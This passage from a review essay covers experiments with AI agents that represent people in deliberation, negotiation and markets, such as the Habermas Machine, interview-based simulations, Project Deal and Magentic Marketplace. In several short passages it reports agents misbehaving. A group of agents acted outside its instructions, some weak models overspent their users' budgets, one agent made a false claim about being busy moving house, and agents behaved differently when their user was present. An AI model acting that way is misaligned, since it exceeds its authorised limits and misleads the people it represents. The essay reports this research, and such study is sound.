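For the solar panels, ten simulated conservatives said what they would personally want from a solar panel company, and a moderator turned their replies into a 50-word description. The single model, GPT-4o, was given the moderator's role and asked for a product that "would resonate with conservatives". For the other two topics, a model drafted a proposal with step-by-step reasoning, three simulated liberals criticised the draft, and another agent revised it. The single model wrote a proposal with step-by-step reasoning, without any revision.

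People clearly preferred the groups' texts, but the experiments don't isolate the reason. The solar panel group made 11 model calls and the other groups made five, while the single model made one. A fairer comparison would be a single model that criticised its own draft three times and then revised it, or one with the survey respondents' descriptions in its prompt.

The instructions also differed, which probably mattered for the solar panels. In pilot tests, a model told to appeal to conservatives wrote ideological pitches, such as one stressing that a veteran had founded the company. The simulated conservatives talked mostly about practical features because they were asked about those. A single model might have produced similar ideas if the prompt had asked what conservative homeowners need from solar panels. The group's lead was smaller in the two experiments with a stronger single model,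 although the topic and audience also changed. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that beating a baseline doesn't make the system helpful in general.

Appealing to an audience is also a narrow way of representing it. Each text had one audience, so no group of agents had to preserve a disagreement between audiences. A description of a charter school can appeal to liberal parents without conveying what those parents think about charter schools. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a system with this ability could help people write propaganda.

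### Group statements that people endorse

The Habermas Machine has the harder task of writing one statement that people who disagree will all accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in the United Kingdom with 5,734 participants in total.

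In a typical round, five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model fine-tuned for this job reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule then treats the predicted rankings as ballots.

The rule is clone-proof, which means that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three members of a group of five favour a compromise that the model has drafted in three slightly different wordings, and the other two favour a fourth draft. If each of the three ranks a different wording first, the fourth draft wins a count of first choices with two votes out of five. Each person has only one ballot, so duplicated voters aren't a problem here.

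The participants then rank a set of the statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. They write private criticisms of the winning statement, the system drafts revised statements in the same way, and they vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revision.

This design is between a single model and a group of agents. One model writes every draft, but the system keeps a separate prediction for each person until the vote, so it never has to fit one score to everyone. The predictions only filter the drafts, because the people themselves vote afterwards.

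To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of their choices between the two, and the mediator's in 44%.

The mediators were not professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The groups couldn't criticise the mediators' statements and have them revised, so this test covers only part of the procedure.

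Another 155 people who weren't in the groups also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediator's. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people prefer the machine's statements than that the machine represents dissenters better than a person would.

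Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence in another way. They converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then placed it on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The criticisms apparently moved the statements towards the minority's view. Because the measure uses a single line, it would not show whether a statement that moved towards the minority's conclusion had dropped the minority's reasons.

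Participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher than those that didn't. Letting people respond to a draft therefore helped, apart from the quality of the model that wrote it.

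Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on each side of the question, also rose by about 8 percentage points. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Some convergence also occurred when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so mediation by either may bring people closer together.

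The human groups stayed much more divided than the debating agents in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which nearly always ended up unanimous. The comparison is rough because those agents had more rounds and different questions, but it gives a reason to doubt that agents' discussions end the same way people's would.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using several agents. The comparison with human mediators changes the writer, the training and the method of choosing a statement at the same time. Tessler and colleagues also tested how much the personalised reward model contributes, but removing it only changes how the system picks among one model's drafts. They found some evidence that their system did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. This suggests that training for the task helps, with or without separate predictions for each person.

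Critics have mostly accepted these numbers but objected to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends on. Tessler and colleagues concede that Habermas Machine participants, who never speak to each other, may miss the chance to build such relationships.

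On consensus, they answer that a group statement needn't express one view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up, adds that a statement of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y" can set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. In the invented city, the statement might be that everyone accepts exemptions for disabled drivers and that only the area of the car-free zone is in dispute. That would be useful, but the training still favours statements that win broad approval, which a vague statement can do by avoiding the dispute.

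### Agents built from one person's own words

AI mediation still takes people's time. A session with the Habermas Machine covered three questions in about an hour. Low and colleagues argue that human attention is now the bottleneck, since a machine can summarise thousands of opinions but participants must still read, write and come back. If an agent could take a person's place for part of the process, more people could take part in more decisions. It would then be important how well the agent can predict that particular person.

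*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, using an existing set of questions about their lives and opinions. Participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five games with real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again.

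In the current version of the study, each simulation is Claude Opus 5.5 prompted with one participant's information and told to imitate that person. Park and colleagues withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the share of 150 General Social Survey questions on which each method matched the participant's first answer.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
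|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the same answer for everyone. Predictions based on the interview were ten points more accurate than that guess, which closed half the gap between its accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. Using interviews and survey answers together closed two thirds of that gap.

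Reports of this work often use a different figure, which comes from an earlier version. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, repeats that the agents were 85% as accurate as participants were in reproducing their own answers. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since an agent can't be expected to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But by that standard, always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person, already scores 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5). The interview agents in the current version would score 87%.

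Rich information also made the simulations less stereotyped. Real participants' attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology. The correlation was 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in simulations with interviews and survey answers. On a subset of 200 people, demographic simulations agreed more often with a simulation given no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). Simulations with interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the uninformed simulation (64%).

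However, the two-hour interviews didn't help predict choices in the money games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Bargaining over a street budget, as a delegate would, is arguably closer to these games than to a survey.

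A city would also want agents to predict opinions on subjects the interview didn't cover. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relies on general knowledge about similar people, which can reintroduce stereotypes.

All 1,052 simulations run on one model, and they don't communicate with each other. They could be described as a large group of agents or as a single model with 1,052 prompts. Either way, Park and colleagues varied the information given to the simulations. Even the language model wasn't essential on the survey. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, although they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question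 they had to predict. An open model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers, reached 75.2%.

No independent team seems to have repeated the interview study. Its current version uses a newer model but the same participants. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) makes a related comparison for attitudes to retirement. It tests agents given only demographics and agents given survey answers against real respondents, but doesn't repeat the interviews.

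*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) trains agents to stand in for people in a discussion, rather than to predict isolated answers. The agents take over one step of the Habermas Machine, in which participants criticize the first group statement. Each agent reads the question, the person's opinion, the draft statement and sometimes further information about the person, then writes the criticism that the person might have written. The data cover 2,290 UK participants, with 1,828 used for training and the other 462 for testing. The test participants' questions were also new to the model.

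Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative need not copy a person's words. What matters is whether the process leads to an outcome that the person would value equally. If g_i(ω) is the value of outcome ω to person i, the error is the difference

E[g_i(ω) | i's own words] − E[g_i(ω) | the agent's words]

where E stands for an average over the statements the mediator might write. The full definition takes the worst case over a range of decision procedures, so that an agent can't look good merely because one procedure is insensitive to what it writes.

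In one example, about a wealth tax, the participant supported some mandatory tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. A fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters generated text that agreed with the draft and included the same worry. The text from a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters only agreed. In the criticism, the participant mentions having said this before, so the larger model may have only had to repeat a point from the opinion it was given.

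When untrained agents replaced one or all of a group's members, the predicted value of the final statement to those members fell significantly, but with fine-tuned agents it fell little or not at all. The experiment used only one decision procedure, however, and Jarrett and colleagues observed that its mediator tends to ignore criticisms that differ from the rest. When an agent replaced one person, an automatic rater scored the final statements as roughly equally close to the original, whichever agent they used. The scores differed more when agents replaced everyone.

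The outcome measure has a serious weakness for anyone concerned with minorities. Suppose four residents praise a draft street plan and a fifth objects that it blocks her only route to the hospital. If the mediator ignores lone objections, an agent that writes "I agree" on her behalf leads to the same plan as her real words would, so it counts as representing her perfectly.

No participant judged the agents. A small model supplied the values by predicting how much each person would agree with a statement, and another model compared the texts. Jarrett and colleagues consider human endorsement the firmest basis for calling something a representative, and recommend it for future work.

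### Whether a simulation may act for a person

Better accuracy wouldn't settle whether an agent represents someone, because accuracy doesn't give it permission to act for them. A neighbour who can predict a woman's vote in every local election still may not fill in her ballot, because she hasn't asked him to and he doesn't answer to her for the result. Jarrett and colleagues define representation as making an absent person's preferences present through a proxy. The legitimacy objection is that this definition leaves out authorisation. Participants who gave Park and colleagues interviews agreed to take part in research, but they didn't appoint an agent to decide for them.

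The second part of the objection is that a simulation can't change its mind on the person's behalf. After two weeks, Park and colleagues' participants gave a different answer to about one question in five, although carelessness or unclear wording explains some of these changes. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds. An agent built from the opinion they wrote at the start would have kept defending the old view.

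Agents may become good enough to predict how deliberation would change a person's views, and Jarrett and colleagues' agents already respond to drafts that the person has never seen. But a resident whose agent is persuaded by an argument hasn't heard it herself. When she does, she may reject it, and until then she has a decision she disagrees with and no explanation of why her agent accepted it. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a similar point about their own system. Much of the benefit of human deliberation comes from its effect on the participants, and simulated deliberation has no such effect.

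The objection's strength depends on how the agent came to speak for someone. It applies fully to a persona that a designer built from survey data, since the respondent doesn't know the persona exists. It is weaker for a delegate that a user set up and can correct or switch off, as on the Habermolt website. That user has given permission, but her permission means less if she never reads what the delegate writes. We can learn how often users read it only by observing real users.

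Most of these researchers accept the objection and propose a more limited role for their agents. Jarrett and colleagues want to use simulated participants to test decision procedures before people use them, and say that agents shouldn't replace human accountability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest using simulated focus groups to find likely concerns, then asking real members of the group whether the results fit. They add that an agent far too inaccurate to replace people can still be a useful tool. For example, a city could test a draft street plan on a hundred simulated residents, discover that nobody had considered hospital access, and show an improved draft to real residents, who could point out anything the simulation got wrong.

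This reply works as long as people decide afterwards and have a real choice, but how a decision is prepared also affects its outcome. In the Habermas Machine, predicted rankings determine which of the many drafts participants see. If the predictions are less accurate for people with unusual views, the draft those people would have preferred may be dropped before anyone votes, and nobody will notice. The city could check for this by adding a few randomly chosen rejected drafts to the ballot and counting how often they win.

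## Observations of agents acting for real users

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, expects millions of agents to act for people in work, commerce and democracy. It argues that faithful representation will then depend on the whole system as well as on each agent. If one agent slightly misreads an instruction and others act on the result, the error can grow with each step, and CIP thinks later feedback from users won't be enough to correct it. It proposes giving each person a representative agent that models their preferences, goals and values and continuously checks what other agents do on their behalf. If a state planned to phase out petrol cars, for example, each citizen's agent would receive a forecast of the effects on their family, and legislators would learn on what conditions people would accept the plan.

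The argument assumes that errors build up instead of cancelling out. They can build up quickly in a chain of agents: if each of 100 handovers has a 1% chance of distorting an instruction, the instruction reaches the end intact only 37% of the time. In a vote, the effect depends on whether the errors favor the same side. Suppose half of a city's residents support a plan and 5% of all delegates report the wrong side. Measured support stays at 50% if the mistakes fall equally on both sides, but rises to 55% if they all turn opponents into supporters. Delegates built on the same underlying model are more likely to make errors in the same direction.

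CIP also assumes that a representative agent can be accurate enough to check the others. It acknowledges that people's values are hard to elicit and that an agent must know when to ask. It suggests testing whether people can tell the agent's choices from their own. In the less demanding evaluation it describes, a model reads a demographic profile and predicts how that group answered CIP's international surveys. Park and colleagues found that demographics predict an individual's answers poorly, so a good score on this evaluation wouldn't show that anyone's agent represents them.

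### A market run by employees' agents

There is little field evidence on agents acting for real users. Probably the most informative trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each participant's answers went into their agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

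Anthropic ran the market four times, but the participants exchanged goods for only one of the runs. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The average fairness ratings were close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the model, so other people might be less satisfied.

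Ten-minute interviews left gaps in the agents' information about their users. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the agent had modelled his taste so accurately, but the agent evidently didn't have, or didn't use, the information that he had no use for a second one.

### Bargaining with assigned goals

Other experiments give participants a goal, which makes mistakes easier to measure. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The experiment assigned each person private values for the chips, so no one had to elicit preferences. Everyone played one game with an advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their proposals, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three assistants used the same model, and participants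 could ignore the help on any turn.

Participants most often preferred the advisor (44%) and least often the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. With the advisor or coach, people often changed or ignored good suggestions. Delegates also made offers that benefited others, and players who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more.

The researchers could call an override a mistake because they had set the chips' values. A resident who overrides an agent on a street plan, however, may be correcting the agent's estimate of what she wants. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest giving users a short time to veto a delegate's action, which would preserve some of these corrections.

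Having the user in the conversation may change the agent's behaviour too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared eight models in seven negotiation games with and without a user present, though the user was apparently simulated. With a user present, the agents' payouts rose by an average of 13.7 on the paper's scale. They rose by 35.8 in a buying and selling game but barely changed in two others. Results from a market like Project Deal, where agents worked unattended, may therefore not apply to agents whose users stay involved.

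### Larger markets in simulation

No real people took part in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulation of a market between customers' agents and businesses' agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, generated up to 100 customers, each with a written request for particular dishes or services and amenities. They scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

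where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal usually costs $10, an agent that pays $9 at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating earns its customer 20 − 9 = 11. An agent that pays $8 at a restaurant without it earns −8.

Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total utility close to the best possible when they received the three best matches for each request, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

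The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60–100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. A customer who saw only the final purchase would have no reason to suspect that a better offer had arrived a moment later.

### Delegates in public decisions

Civic pilots exist, but no one seems to have published a comparison of what delegates decided with what their users would have decided. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* presents delegates that users can correct, like those on Habermolt, as a way to include people who don't take part themselves.

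The Bhutan AI Residency (2026) describes Simocracy, a platform where personal "sims" debate proposals and divide a budget. Each sim writes a curve for every proposal, showing the value of each additional amount of money. An algorithm then uses these values to allocate the budget in small steps. Unless the platform limits the curves, a sim could probably get more money for its favourite proposals by exaggerating their value.

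The evidence on voting is theoretical. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that artificial delegates for absent voters produce results in line with full turnout. The original study, *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), considers a series of votes in which delegates estimate which candidates absent voters would approve. One of its measures counts a result as a match if it agrees with either the full-turnout result or the result among people who voted. Delegates that never changed a result would therefore get a perfect score, so this measure alone can't show that absent voters gained representation.

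Delegates may also not follow a real deliberation closely. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents per model from survey records of a 2017 South Korean poll on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

### The missing single-model market

None of these trials compares separate delegates with one model that serves everyone. In Project Deal, that model could have read all 69 interviews and matched buyers with sellers directly. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between gives them a joint gain of $40, and their agents haggle over how to split it. A single model could find the same trade and simply set the price at $60. But people would have to trust it with their price limits, and they would have an incentive to misstate them.

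Users' satisfaction with their delegates therefore doesn't establish that each person needed a separate one. Markets also don't test what happens when people disagree about a shared decision, such as a city's street plan, because one employee can buy a snowboard while another buys ping-pong balls.

### Unequal agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as gaps in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise because some people have better agents than others, or have agents when others don't. Project Deal measured one such gap. In two of its four runs, each participant's agent had an equal chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know which model their agent used.

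| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so the differences are relatively large. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts because agents chose which deals to make, and the stronger model may have found better opportunities.

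Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On average, they rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. With so few people, statistical significance would have required at least 20 to prefer Opus, so this result doesn't rule out that many people could tell the difference. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. However, they saw the results of all four runs side by side, a comparison that someone with only one agent wouldn't have.

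*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a simulation with larger purchases. Agents bargained over real products, including cars and houses, with invented buyers and budgets. Buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7–14% less, than in negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Some weak models also exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 0.4%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the poorest users would face the greatest risk.

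The user's instructions can matter too. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a strategy for agents that would negotiate over a used car. Everyone had the same goal and could test the strategy before submitting it. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. *Agentic Interactions* calls the skill of instructing agents "machine fluency" and reports that better models made little difference.

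That conflicts with Project Deal, where the model mattered and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. One possible reason is that Claude's interviews supplied the material for every agent's prompt in Project Deal, which would have reduced the advantage of people who are good at writing prompts. If so, a structured interview could be an easy way to narrow the gap. Park and colleagues' finding that interviews improve predictions makes it plausible that people with more data on file get better outcomes, but none of these trials tested this by randomly varying how much information an agent had about its user.

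*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a baseline service that gives everyone an adequate agent, which would reduce gaps between models but not between users' instructions. The other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. In Project Deal, this system would have protected Haiku's users from Opus, but it would also have cut them off from about half of their possible trading partners. It is even less suitable for civic decisions, because everyone affected has to take part in the same process. The paper adds that agents could reduce other inequalities, such as the power that online platforms have over their users.

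Market rules could remove some advantages without changing the agents. For example, if agents accept the first offer they receive, the market could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order. Agents might still favour the offer they read first, but a business could no longer gain by replying faster.

### Tracing a bad decision

Suppose delegates in the invented city approve a street plan that blocks a resident's only route to the hospital. The interview may never have asked about the hospital, her agent may have known but failed to mention it, a summary may have left out her objection, or the objection may have reached the final vote and lost. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only the last concerns the voting rule. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents had acted outside its instructions, so the cause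 may not appear in any instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the records separate agents leave can help people find the cause of a bad result. When Qwen3-14B performed badly in Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues read the logs of seven trials and found that it sometimes stopped before paying, confused its role or bought things indiscriminately. Zhu, Sun and colleagues read negotiations in which buyers paid more than the retail price and found that the buyers' agents had often revealed their budgets early. Simocracy's developers say that users can audit and revoke their sims' signed records, but this only describes the design and doesn't show that anyone has used the records to trace a bad decision.

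Transcripts can also be misleading. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic thinks the model was probably playing the part of a person online, but a reader might have taken the claim for a fact about the user. Even an accurate transcript can't establish which part of the system caused the outcome.

To find that out, investigators can change one part and run the process again. Bansal and colleagues did something similar when they gave agents perfect search results, which separated search failures from failures in the later choice. In the hospital case, the city could rerun the discussion with the resident's objection added to her agent's instructions, then rerun it with the original instructions and a different voting rule. Because language models give different answers on different runs, the city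 would have to repeat each version many times. It would also need the original interviews, prompts and model versions, and it couldn't repeat the process exactly if a developer had withdrawn one of the models.
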